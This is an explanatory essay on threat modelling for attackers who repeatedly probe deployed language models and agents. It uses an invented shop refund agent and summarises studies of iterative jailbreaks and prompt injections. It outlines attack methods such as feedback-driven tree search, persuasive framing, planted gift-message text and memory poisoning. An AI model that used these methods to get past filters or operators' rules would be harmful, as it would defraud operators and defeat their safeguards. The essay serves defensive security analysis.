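# Threat modelling for automated attackers that repeatedly probe deployed AI systems

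## Background: threat models, adversarial examples and repeated probing

A threat model is an explicit statement of who might attack a system, what they want and know, what resources they have and how they could attack. Security engineers write one before they choose defences and revisit it when the system changes. Threat modelling is harder when the attacker is a program, often itself a language model, that sends a live AI system many inputs and chooses each one based on the replies to earlier ones. Much of the theory of attacks on machine learning developed around an attacker who acts once.

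The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *threat modeling* defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and defending sides. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a working group of practitioners reduced it to four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

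*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of the four questions, which Shostack, a security consultant, refined between 2006 and 2014. Asking "What can go wrong?" lets a team avoid arguing over what counts as a threat. The third question covers more than repairs, since a team may mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. A shop whose AI agent can issue refunds might cap the refunds, remove the refund tool, accept some losses or insure against them. Shostack differs slightly from the Manifesto group on the last question, preferring "good job" to the group's "good enough", which he considers hard to assess and a distraction from the long run.

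For an AI system, the answer to the first question largely determines what a team studies. If the answer is "a language model", the team will study what the model refuses to write. If it is "a model, a mail filter, a refund tool and some account rules", the team will study all of these together. An attacker faces the whole system, so "target" below refers to all of it.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

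Machine-learning researchers needed a description of the attacker precise enough to run experiments on. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first published in 2013, studied classifiers that separate legitimate inputs from malicious ones, such as spam filters and detectors of harmful PDF files. They described the attacker under three headings:

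- **Goal.** The attacker tries to get one malicious sample past the classifier, and by a wide margin, because a sample that barely passes will fail once the defender nudges the threshold.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may have the training data, the features the classifier uses, the type of algorithm or the trained model itself. The list also includes feedback, meaning the labels that the classifier returns for samples of the attacker's choosing.
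- **Capability.** The attacker can make only certain changes. In a PDF file it is feasible to add content but not to remove it.

The scheme therefore included the target's replies from the start, but gave them a small role. An attacker with limited knowledge trained a substitute classifier, using the target's answers as labels where it could get them, and then developed the attack offline against the substitute.

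Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) kept the three headings in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, their guidelines for testing defences. They argued that every defence needs them because, without a stated attacker, the claim that a classifier is robust is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. It is trivial, for example, if the attacker may rewrite the model's internal numbers. They also asked researchers to follow what cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, except perhaps for a small secret such as a key. A year earlier, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had said that any compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query it.

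The taxonomy that NIST (2025) published for attacks on machine learning still sorts them by goals, capabilities and knowledge, and counts query access as a capability. It uses the common terms white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or no knowledge, possibly with query access) and grey-box (anything between). The headings of goals, capabilities and knowledge do not account for time. They describe what the attacker knows at the outset, so an analyst who fills them in only once will not record how that knowledge grows over two hundred attempts.

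### Adversarial examples and the one-shot problem

An adversarial example is, broadly, an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research has used the term more narrowly, for an input that the model would handle correctly if the attacker had not made a small change to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise that made the digits hardly readable, while much fainter designed changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore described these changes as small but worst-case perturbations in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

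The classic problem fits on one line. Let f be the classifier, x an input with correct label y, d the change and e the largest change allowed. The attacker looks for a d such that

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ y.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change under a given measure. For images, a common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. If those values run from 0 to 255 and e is 8, no value may change by more than about 3 percent of the range. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest d that produces a chosen wrong label.

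Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the bounded version into training. Write L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker picks the worst d within the bound, and the defender picks the θ that makes even this worst loss small on average:

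minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(θ, x + d, y) ].

A network they trained this way on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, still classified 46 percent of the images correctly under their strongest attack. The great merit of the one-shot formula is that the data and the bound are public, so another laboratory can try to lower that figure.

The formula is limited by what it holds constant. It fixes the bound e and a single input x, so an attacker who finds x hard to attack cannot switch to another input. It also assumes that f does not change and the defender does nothing while the attacker works. No term in the formula represents a reply from the live system. The attack that Mądry and colleagues used takes many steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, but it computes them from known parameters, so a live service would receive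 only the final image.

Some attacks from the same period did work by querying the model. Carlini and colleagues list the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label that the model returns but requires many more queries. Researchers judged it by the size of the final d. They treated the queries only as computation, not as something a defender might notice.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that limiting attackers to small changes made the problem a toy game with little bearing on security. Real attackers seldom need to keep their changes small. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the audience does not mind. Gilmer and colleagues also asked who moves first and whether the game repeats. If the attacker's method does not depend on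 the defender's model, it produces inputs with a stable pattern, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. There is no fixed pattern to learn when the method depends on the model. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what such attackers know, observes that the optimisation view of the problem had not particularly addressed who moves first or whether the game repeats, and calls both key to a practical understanding.

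Carlini and colleagues conceded that the bounded threat model is "highly limited" but defended it as a minimum, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. That seems right, but resisting tiny changes does not show that a model would resist such an attacker. Researchers still use the small-change problem, for instance in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), and it remains a sensible starting point for image classifiers.

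### Language models and agents as targets

Most of the formula's terms lose their meaning for a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why. An attacker may send any text, so there is no natural bound e. Whether an attack has succeeded is a matter of judgement, and researchers often use a second language model to make that judgement. Companies also update their models without announcement, so f may change within days.

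An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents to resist attack, describes an agent that starts with trusted instructions from its operator and a trusted task from its user. At each step, the agent writes text and may call a tool. The tool returns an observation, such as a document or an email, which is added to what the agent can see at the next step. Observations come from outside and should not be trusted, but language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

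This gives attackers two routes, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone tries to make the model act against its user or operator by planting text in data it reads. A slide presentation by NIST's Apostol Vassilev lists misuse, the deliberate circumvention of an owner's restrictions, as an attacker goal for generative AI, alongside the older goals of disrupting a system, corrupting its output and extracting private information. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a model can simply refuse a jailbreak, but an agent that finds an injected instruction in an email has to ignore it and still use the rest of the email to finish the job.

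Each input an attacker submits is a query, and whatever the attacker observes afterwards is feedback. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: to the model's internals, to the scores it assigns to possible next words, and to the finished text alone. Outsiders who attack a commercial product usually see only the finished text, and sometimes only a notice that a filter has blocked the message. When the target is an agent, feedback can also arrive outside the conversation, for example as money in an account.

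### The shop's support agent

An invented system makes these terms concrete. An online shop runs a support agent that reads customer mail and can issue refunds. For every incoming mail the agent opens a ticket, or continues an existing one, and it draws on these texts:

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Operating instructions and refund policy | Shop staff |
| Incoming mail and text attachments | Anyone with an email address |
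| Order records | The shop's checkout system, plus a gift-message field that the buyer fills in |
| Delivery notes | The courier company's drivers |
| Earlier mail in the same ticket | The customer and the agent |

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the access they require, from the application's input box, to the data a model looks up, to its weights and training data. Outsiders here have only the more limited kinds of access, but they have it in several places. One of these, the gift message, is easy to overlook because it is inside a record that the shop produced.

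The agent has four tools, which let it look up an order, send a reply, refund an order up to 100 euros, and pass a ticket to a human clerk. Only the clerk can approve larger sums. The shop allows one refund per order and returns the money to the original means of payment. An attacker therefore has to buy something first, and gains by keeping both the goods and the refund. Anyone can open an account with an email address, and one person can open several.

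A stateless filter scores each incoming mail in isolation before it reaches the agent and diverts suspicious ones to the clerk. The sender of a diverted mail gets an automatic note that a member of staff will reply, and so learns that the filter reacted. The shop logs each mail with its time, sender, account and order number, the filter's verdict, every tool call with the amount, and the agent's reply. It keeps these records for 90 days. Nobody compares tickets from different accounts unless a clerk becomes suspicious, so the shop has low linkability, meaning little ability to tell that separate accounts belong to one attacker.

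The shop is the operator, and it has the agent treat email as data to process. An email that tries to redirect the agent is therefore a prompt injection, even when a genuine customer sends it. If the same customer typed the same words into a chat window where the agent takes requests, most researchers would call it a jailbreak. The distinction depends on how the shop has set up the agent and may not matter to the attacker.

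### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on attacks use the word "adaptive" in two senses. In the machine-learning literature, an adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, while in the security community it is one who refines the attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. He and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote, calling the first defence-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive.

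In 2019, Carlini and colleagues used "adaptive" in the machine-learning sense, to describe an adversary who adapts to what the defender has done. NIST also uses this sense and classifies adaptive attacks under white-box knowledge, as the case where an analyst tracks what the attacker knows about the mitigations.

At the shop, a purely defence-adaptive attacker might read the filter vendor's public documentation, work out what kind of email the filter would miss, and send a single email. A purely iterative-adaptive attacker starts out knowing nothing about the filter. They send an email, see whether the agent answers or the automatic note comes back, change something and try again. After forty emails they have a rough idea of what gets through. An attacker who is both starts with a guess based on the documentation and revises it after each reply.

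The distinction matters because a measure that hinders one attacker may do nothing to the other. If the shop limits how many mails an account can send, or makes its automatic notes less informative, it slows the attacker who needs replies but not the one who sends a single well-prepared mail. Keeping the filter's design secret mainly hinders the second attacker, and only while the design stays secret. A vendor's claim that a product withstands "adaptive attacks" is therefore of little use to the shop unless the vendor specifies which kind.

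The strongest published tests combine knowledge of the defence with repeated attempts. In He and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the agent's architecture, input format and defence mechanism, and can query the deployed agent repeatedly and watch what it does. Nasr and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one that knows the defence and has considerable resources. They let this attacker make repeated attempts, and broke 12 published defences.

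### What automation adds

A person can probe a system repeatedly, but a program can make many more attempts in the same time. In the tests by He and colleagues, one language model rewrites the injected text based on the results of previous versions, and another scores how close each version came to success. One of their search methods, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, branches out from promising attempts and drops weak ones. Another, a genetic search, runs for 31 generations of eight candidates each. Each method is limited to about 250 attempts per task. At ten minutes per email, a person would need more than forty hours to make that many attempts, while a program needs little more than the time the target takes to answer.

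When an attempt takes only a few calls to a language model, even a method that fails 99 times in 100 may also be worth using, provided the target tolerates the failures. However, He et al. consider these searches too resource-intensive for producing thousands of training examples and use them only for testing. The resources needed also vary widely with the method. Nasr et al. mention an older technique that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, 256,000 in all, to find one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Any shop would notice that many emails, but it might mistake 250 spread over several accounts for an ordinary week's mail.

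Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they faced, and judged in October 2025 that expert humans still routinely outperformed automated attacks. Attacking models have improved since then, so that ranking may no longer hold. Automation is a threat either way, because a mediocre attacker with many low-cost attempts can still get through. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they deliberately ignored cost and gave their attackers ample computing power. The shop also has to ask whether anyone would find an attack worthwhile for 100 euros.

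A program can also keep probing without getting bored, wait out a temporary block, and start again on the day the shop updates its model. It can store every mail and every reply, and apply what it learned through one account to the next. The shop's log contains much the same history, but the filter never uses it.

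## Deciding whether a one-shot analysis is enough

A one-shot analysis takes little work and is easy to repeat. An analyst collects test inputs, sends each one to the target and counts the successes. Modelling an attacker who reads the replies takes more work and requires more assumptions, such as how many accounts the attacker can open and what the attacker can learn from each reply. The extra work is worthwhile only where such an attacker can do much better than one who sends a fixed set of inputs, and that depends on the deployment.

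### Inputs, lists and policies

Write x for an attempt and r for the feedback that follows it. A one-shot attacker picks the x that is most likely to succeed, or a fixed list x₁, …, xₖ. A repeated attacker picks a policy π, which is a rule for turning the history of attempts and replies into the next attempt:

xₜ₊₁ = π(x₁, r₁, …, xₜ, rₜ).

A fixed list is a policy that ignores the replies, so the best policy does at least as well as the best list of the same length, and it can do far better. Suppose the shop's agent approves a refund for anyone who quotes the order's four-digit return number, and also gives that number to anyone who asks about the order. An attacker knows both facts but not the number, and can send two mails from separate accounts. The policy "ask for the number, then quote whatever comes back" always succeeds. The best fixed list is two different guesses, which succeed 2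 times in 10,000. Both attackers start with the same knowledge, but the one following the policy learns the number from the first reply before writing the second mail.

Much less informative replies can also help the attacker. Say the shop uses one of three mail filters, each equally likely, and the attacker has three wordings, A, B and C, each of which wins a refund under only one filter, a different one for each wording. The attacker sends A first. If it fails, the automatic note means that B will work, and an ordinary refusal from the agent means that C will. The attacker therefore needs at most two mails, whereas any two wordings chosen in advance fail a third of the time.

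A fixed list of three mails would also have succeeded every time, so feedback saves this attacker only one mail. But the saving can grow quickly. If the attacker can tell two kinds of failure apart, a policy of ten attempts can include up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different inputs, compared with ten in a fixed list, although the attacker still sends at most ten. If every failure looks the same, the policy also contains only ten inputs, and the attacker gains nothing by reading the replies.

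*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, makes the same distinction. An offline attack writes all its prompts before the conversation starts, while an online attack writes each prompt in response to the conversation so far. Three of the five published methods examined in the paper plan offline, but all five can rewrite a failed prompt, so even the offline planners react to the target to some extent.

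The adaptivity gap is the ratio between what the best adaptive policy achieves and what the best fixed plan achieves. It has been studied in stochastic probing, where someone can test only some of many uncertain options, such as possible matches between kidney donors and patients. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, proved that the gap is at most 2 for a broad class of these problems with diminishing returns, so the best fixed plan achieves at least half as much as the best adaptive policy. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs other cases in which the gap grows with the number of options.

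The factor of 2 offers little reassurance to someone defending an AI system, because stochastic probing usually assumes that the options are independent, so that testing one reveals nothing about the others. An attacker whose mail is refused learns something about the next one, because the same filter screens both. In the return-number example, the gap is 5,000.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

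This distinction appears in the theory of online algorithms, which have to answer each request before seeing the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin et al., 1994) defines an oblivious adversary as one that knows the algorithm but fixes the whole sequence of requests before the algorithm starts. An adaptive adversary bases each request on the algorithm's earlier answers. Formally, it is a series of functions from the answers so far to the next request or a decision to stop, so it is a policy.

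*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives a small example of a computer that has two pages of memory and keeps one of them in a fast cache. Whenever a request misses the cache, the algorithm chooses at random which page to keep there. An oblivious adversary who wants every request to miss has to guess each time, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten misses in a row. An adaptive adversary sees which page is in the cache and requests the other one, so every request misses.

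For larger caches, Ben-David and colleagues compare an algorithm's cache misses with the fewest possible for the same requests. With a cache of 100 pages, the best randomised algorithm can keep its expected misses to about 5.2 times that minimum against any oblivious adversary. Against the strongest kind of adaptive adversary, randomness does not help, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 100 times the minimum. A defence that relies on chance can therefore do well on a fixed test set but badly against an attacker who observes its behaviour and adapts.

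The oblivious adversary has read the algorithm, so it is defence-adaptive but not iterative-adaptive. Ben-David and colleagues also note that an adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one against a deterministic algorithm, because anyone who knows the algorithm can predict every answer. Feedback is useful only to an attacker who is unsure of something, either because the target behaves randomly or because it contains a secret. Both conditions usually hold for commercial language-model products, which sample their replies at random and have instructions that their operators keep private.

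Cryptographers draw a slightly different distinction between non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits encrypted messages of their own choosing and sees them decrypted. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) compares a non-adaptive version (CCA1) with an adaptive one (CCA2). In CCA1, this access ends before the attacker receives the challenge, which is the encrypted message they have to break. In CCA2, it continues afterwards for every message except the challenge. "Non-adaptive" here means only that the queries cannot depend on the challenge, so they can still depend on one another.

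In one of their proofs, Bellare and colleagues build an encryption scheme that an attacker can break completely with two queries by choosing the second after seeing the answer to the first. The public key includes a string u. Submitting u for decryption returns a secret random string v, and then submitting v returns the secret key. An attacker who had to write both queries in advance would need to guess v. Yet the scheme provably meets a demanding definition of security against attackers who cannot request decryptions. Bellare and colleagues suggested that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should mean the adaptive version by default, since a scheme that keeps messages private under adaptive attack also meets the other five definitions they compared.

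Such attacks were already practical in 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages under a widely used standard. His attack repeatedly sent altered messages to a server, and each reply gave one bit of information by showing whether the message had the correct format.

More recent work on data streams studies programs that summarise more data than they can store, for example to spot unusual network traffic. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, explain that the classical guarantees hold for fixed inputs and often fail when later data depends on earlier outputs. The proofs assume that the data is independent of the program's random choices, but each output reveals a little about those choices. An attacker may not need many rounds to exploit this. *Relaxed Models for Adversarial Streaming* (2023) mentions an attack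 on CountSketch, a standard method of this kind, that adapts only twice.

### Repeated attacks on agents

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how much repeated attempts help attackers against language-model agents. In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, an agent does a job such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of what the agent reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, served as both attackers and defenders. Each of the nine pairings fought five battles per scenario, 945 in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds per battle and saw the agent's earlier replies and feedback from the scoring program.

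In an earlier version of *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attack success rate per battle was 0 to 1 percent counting only the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 percent over all 15 rounds, depending on the defending model. The three attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker. The revised version excludes 13 wins that did not meet the paper's success criterion, which lowers the 15-round range to 7.9 to 16.8 percent and the gain from combining attackers to between 1.7 and 2.2 times. The three attackers together also fought three times as many battles as any one of them, so the additional successful attacks may be due as much to the number of battles as to differences between the attackers.

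The rise from almost zero probably overstates the value of feedback. Jain and colleagues scored the same battles at an earlier cut-off and did not ask the attackers for their best single attempt, so an attacker with 15 rounds may have used the first to explore. Even an attacker who learns nothing from feedback is also more likely to succeed in 15 attempts than in one.

In a smaller experiment, Jain and colleagues separated the effect of learning from that of repetition by giving every attacker 15 attempts but hiding the history from half of them. Attackers who saw the history won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none. With so few battles, the true win rate without history could be as high as 9.6 percent, still well below 36 percent. Opus 4.6 scored 11 of the 13 wins, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on how well the attacker uses the replies. The attackers without history could not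 see their own earlier attempts either and may have repeated themselves, which weakens the comparison. A carefully varied list of 15 inputs might have won a few battles.

Zhang and colleagues found that repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy can rival methods that devise a range of strategies. Their attackers could still rewrite failed prompts and decide when to start again, so the result casts doubt on elaborate planning more than on adapting to the target's replies. The ranking of methods also changed once all had the same number of turns and retries, so a published attack success rate partly measures how long the attacker was allowed to search.

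Each attempt in the main benchmark reached a fresh session, where the defender had no memory of earlier attempts. That is realistic for a shop that treats every new ticket separately, but it gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage if the real agent sees the whole exchange. In a separate test with Opus 4.6 as the attacker, giving the defenders memory cut the attacker's wins from 31 to 17 out of 54. Nearly all of the improvement came from a scenario where an agent extracts tasks from a meeting transcript. Wins there fell from 13 to 1 out of 18, but they fell only from 13 to 11 in a scenario where the agent can see a previous user's password.

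Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful sequences unchanged. They worked in 67 percent of trials against the same model but in 12 percent against the other two models. Once one attacker has found a sequence by trial and error, others can send it as a fixed list. The shop should therefore include known attacks in its one-shot tests, but a list recorded against somebody else's agent will probably understate the danger to its own.

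### Search and persuasion against chat models

The evidence on jailbreaks is more mixed. In June 2026 the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) published a study of automated attacks on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and summarised it in *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026). The institute later added Fable 5.1. The latest version covers 7,826 harmful requests, or intents, and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree that the reply is harmful.

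| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Static obfuscation disguises a request by encoding it, splitting it up or wrapping it in a template. One-shot persuasion puts the request in a plausible setting, such as a compliance team that models fraud, and sends it once. Tree search rewords the request in response to the target's replies. The figures for persuasion and tree search are shares of intents, while those for obfuscation are shares of roughly 50,000 attempts, several for each intent. This difference does not explain the gap, because even if each of the 80 successful obfuscated attempts against Opus 4.8 had achieved a different intent, the share of intents would be about 1 percent.

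AI4I concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones decisively. Tree search does beat static obfuscation decisively, but it uses plausible framing as well as feedback. One-shot persuasion also uses plausible framing, without any feedback. Against Fable 5.1, a one-shot test of persuasion would have found a success rate within about one percentage point of tree search's. Against Fable 5, the same test would have found a rate only a twelfth as high as tree search's.

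A little over half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step, and few needed more than two. But the searches stopped after three steps, so they could not have found attacks that need more. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, more than half of the successes came after the fifth round. The difference may lie in the targets, since an attacker only has to get a chat model to answer a harmful question, but has to get an agent to fill in a particular field in a particular record.

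The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain because AI4I changed the attacking model between rounds, from one version of the open-weight model Qwen to a newer one. A stronger attacker could explain some of Fable 5.1's higher figures, but it does not easily explain why success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but AI4I has not done this. The comparison between persuasion and tree search on Fable 5.1 avoids this problem because both used the newer attacker, although tree search also used it to score its own attempts.

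Attack success rates also depend on how often a model answers. Fable 5 gave an empty reply, which cannot be harmful, to 44 percent of the attempts in these two families. Among the attempts that drew an answer, tree search succeeded against the three models at similar rates, between 9.7 and 12.1 percent, while persuasion still ranged from 0.7 to 9.5 percent. The gap between one-shot and repeated attacks therefore varies considerably even between versions of one developer's model, so an analyst cannot safely assume that the gap measured on one version applies to another.

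The study tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a company would add. These could lower every figure, but an attacker could also learn from a filter whose decisions are visible.

### A decision procedure

An analyst can go through the following steps for each harmful outcome and each route by which an attacker could reach it.

1. Check whether a rule outside the model prevents the outcome whatever the attacker sends. If it does, test the rule and stop.
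2. Try a varied set of single inputs, including persuasive ones and known attacks. If these succeed too often, fix that first.
3. Ask whether the attacker can afford a second attempt. If not, a one-shot analysis is enough, provided it assumes a well-prepared input.
4. Ask whether the attacker can observe anything that depends on what they do not yet know. If so, model a repeated attacker. If not, a fixed list will do.
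5. Ask whether earlier attempts change what later ones can do, through stored state or tools. If so, analyse whole sequences, even if the attacker sees no replies.

The first step matters because a guarantee that covers every input in every state also covers every policy an attacker could follow. If the payment system rejects all refunds above 100 euros, an attacker cannot get around the limit by learning more about the language model. A filter with a 1 percent error rate on a test set offers no such guarantee, since an attacker can search for inputs that the filter gets wrong.

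How much an attacker is willing to spend depends on what a successful attack is worth to them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker must spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated 14,000 dollars. Someone seeking a single 100-euro refund would never spend that much, but they also don't need a universal jailbreak. AI4I's attackers got past Fable 5's refusals on hundreds of individual requests.

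The attacker who matters most may get only one attempt. For example, a supplier might submit a single bid to an automated tender and hear the result a month later. The one-shot analysis should still assume that this supplier has practised on a similar system, because the defender may never see that practice.

Whether a system stores state is a separate question from whether the attacker can see its replies. In the return-number example, the attacker used two accounts and had to read the first reply. Within a single ticket, a fixed second mail could refer to "the number you just gave me" without the attacker reading anything. The offline attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe rely on a conversation that accumulates in this way. *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of 644 test cases for multi-step attacks on agents, includes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that affects the agent later.

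Tools are another reason to look at sequences. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds attacks from tool calls that each look harmless but do damage in combination. At the shop, looking up an order and sending a reply are each routine, but together they could send one customer's address to another. An analyst who tests each call separately would miss this.

### Applying the procedure to the support agent

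The shop has to give different answers for different routes.

| Route or outcome | What the attacker observes | Cost of another attempt | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund through incoming mail | The agent's reply, the automatic note, the refund itself | Close to nothing | Repeated attacker |
| Refund through the gift message | The same, once the buyer writes to the shop | Another order | Repeated attacker with few attempts |
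| Refund through a delivery note | Usually nothing | A delivery, and some risk to the driver's job | One-shot, with a well-prepared input |
| Refund above 100 euros without the clerk | Not relevant | Not relevant | Test of the limit in the payment system |

Mail is the clearest case for modelling a repeated attacker, because every attempt gets a reply and the filter is stateless. The limit of one refund per order does not cap the number of attempts, so an attacker can keep writing about the same order until a refund arrives.

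Gift messages need to be analysed together with mail. The buyer can fill in the field once, but the agent rereads it every time it looks up the order. An attacker who pays for one order can therefore make many attempts by varying the mails while the planted text stays the same. The delivery note would also need a repeated-attacker model if a driver worked with a customer who could see the agent's replies.

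Two of Jain and colleagues' scenarios resemble the shop. In one, an agent drafts replies to support tickets and the attacker tries to get a referral code into any of them. Attackers won 30 of 45 battles. In the other, an agent reviews expenses and the attacker tries to have a claim approved automatically, which is closer to a refund. Attackers won 2 of 45. Because the results differ so much, the shop cannot estimate its own risk from the benchmark's average. Even the lower rate would matter, since each of those battles lasted at most 15 rounds and someone attacking the shop can keep writing.

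## Stating what the attacker wants and what counts as success

Jain and colleagues could count the attackers' wins because they had a written criterion for a win. A threat model for a live system needs a similar criterion, or end condition, for each of the attacker's goals. An end condition is a statement about the world that someone can judge true or false after a campaign.

A success criterion should describe something a tester can check, such as "The payment log shows a refund for an order that the policy does not cover, and no clerk approved it." A tester who knows the order can look this up. "The attacker tricks the agent into paying a refund" does not qualify, because two people could look at the same refund and disagree about whether it was a trick.

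Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a threat model for jailbreaks as a criterion for which replies count as successes, a distribution over the harmful requests that attackers might make, and the conditions under which attackers work. The criterion is an ideal, such as the verdict of an expert who applies a company's policy correctly, and experiments use a fallible judge in place of that expert. A criterion can also be exact but worthless, as in their hypothetical example of one that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

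The end condition must also specify how many attempts count towards one goal. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89 percent for its own jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one. The new method could pick the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply, so the two figures measure different things.

### Why this is harder than counting misclassifications

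An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier assigns the wrong label, which a program can check by comparing that label with the correct one. A program cannot check free text this way. Rando and colleagues describe how researchers at first searched replies for fixed phrases and later used language models as judges. Many of these automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge replies, because they cannot tell, for example, whether bomb-making instructions would work. Some successes are trivial because the attacker gains nothing new, as when a model repeats a harmful text on request.

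Vendors sometimes update models without announcing it, so a team that cannot reproduce another team's attack may not know whether the first team made a mistake or the vendor changed the model. Reports of attacks on live systems should therefore include the test date and, if the vendor discloses it, the version number.

Rando and colleagues also point out that a model can be perfectly safe by refusing every request, so a low attack success rate means little unless the system remains useful. A general-purpose model has no single task on which to check usefulness, but the shop's agent has a narrow job. The shop can therefore pair each attack test with a test of ordinary service, such as counting how many of 100 valid refund claims the agent still pays.

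Even the list of attacker goals can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study and found a question about how to use adult dating apps among them. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The workshop talk *How (not) to hack AI?* also criticised many safety benchmarks for no longer matching companies' policies.

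### Six goals and their end conditions

An attacker who can probe the target repeatedly can pursue goals that a single input would rarely achieve. The thresholds below are examples, and an analyst would set them to suit the system.

| Goal | Example of an end condition |
|---|---|
| One forbidden answer | The reply covers at least half as many points on an expert checklist as an unguarded model's reply |
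| A reusable input | One fixed text gets such answers to six of eight test questions, each in a new conversation |
| An unauthorised tool action | The tool's log shows a completed action that the operator's rules forbid |
| Training data, or a copy of the model's behaviour | The attacker has a passage that matches the training text, or a copy that agrees with the target on 95 of 100 new inputs |
| A harmful whole made from permitted answers | The attacker can complete a forbidden task that they could not complete before |
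| Blocked service | Over a week, more than a tenth of genuine users wait longer than a set time |

When an attacker wants a forbidden answer, success depends on the content of the whole reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, grades replies on whether they cover a minimum number of points on a checklist, use the key terms correctly and offer concrete steps. A reply that opens with "Sure, here is how" and then offers nothing specific would fail.

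Analysts who count an attack as successful whenever the model starts to comply can badly overstate how well the attack works. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, and then jailbroke them. Some attacks got past the refusals but reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent, while others had almost no effect on accuracy.

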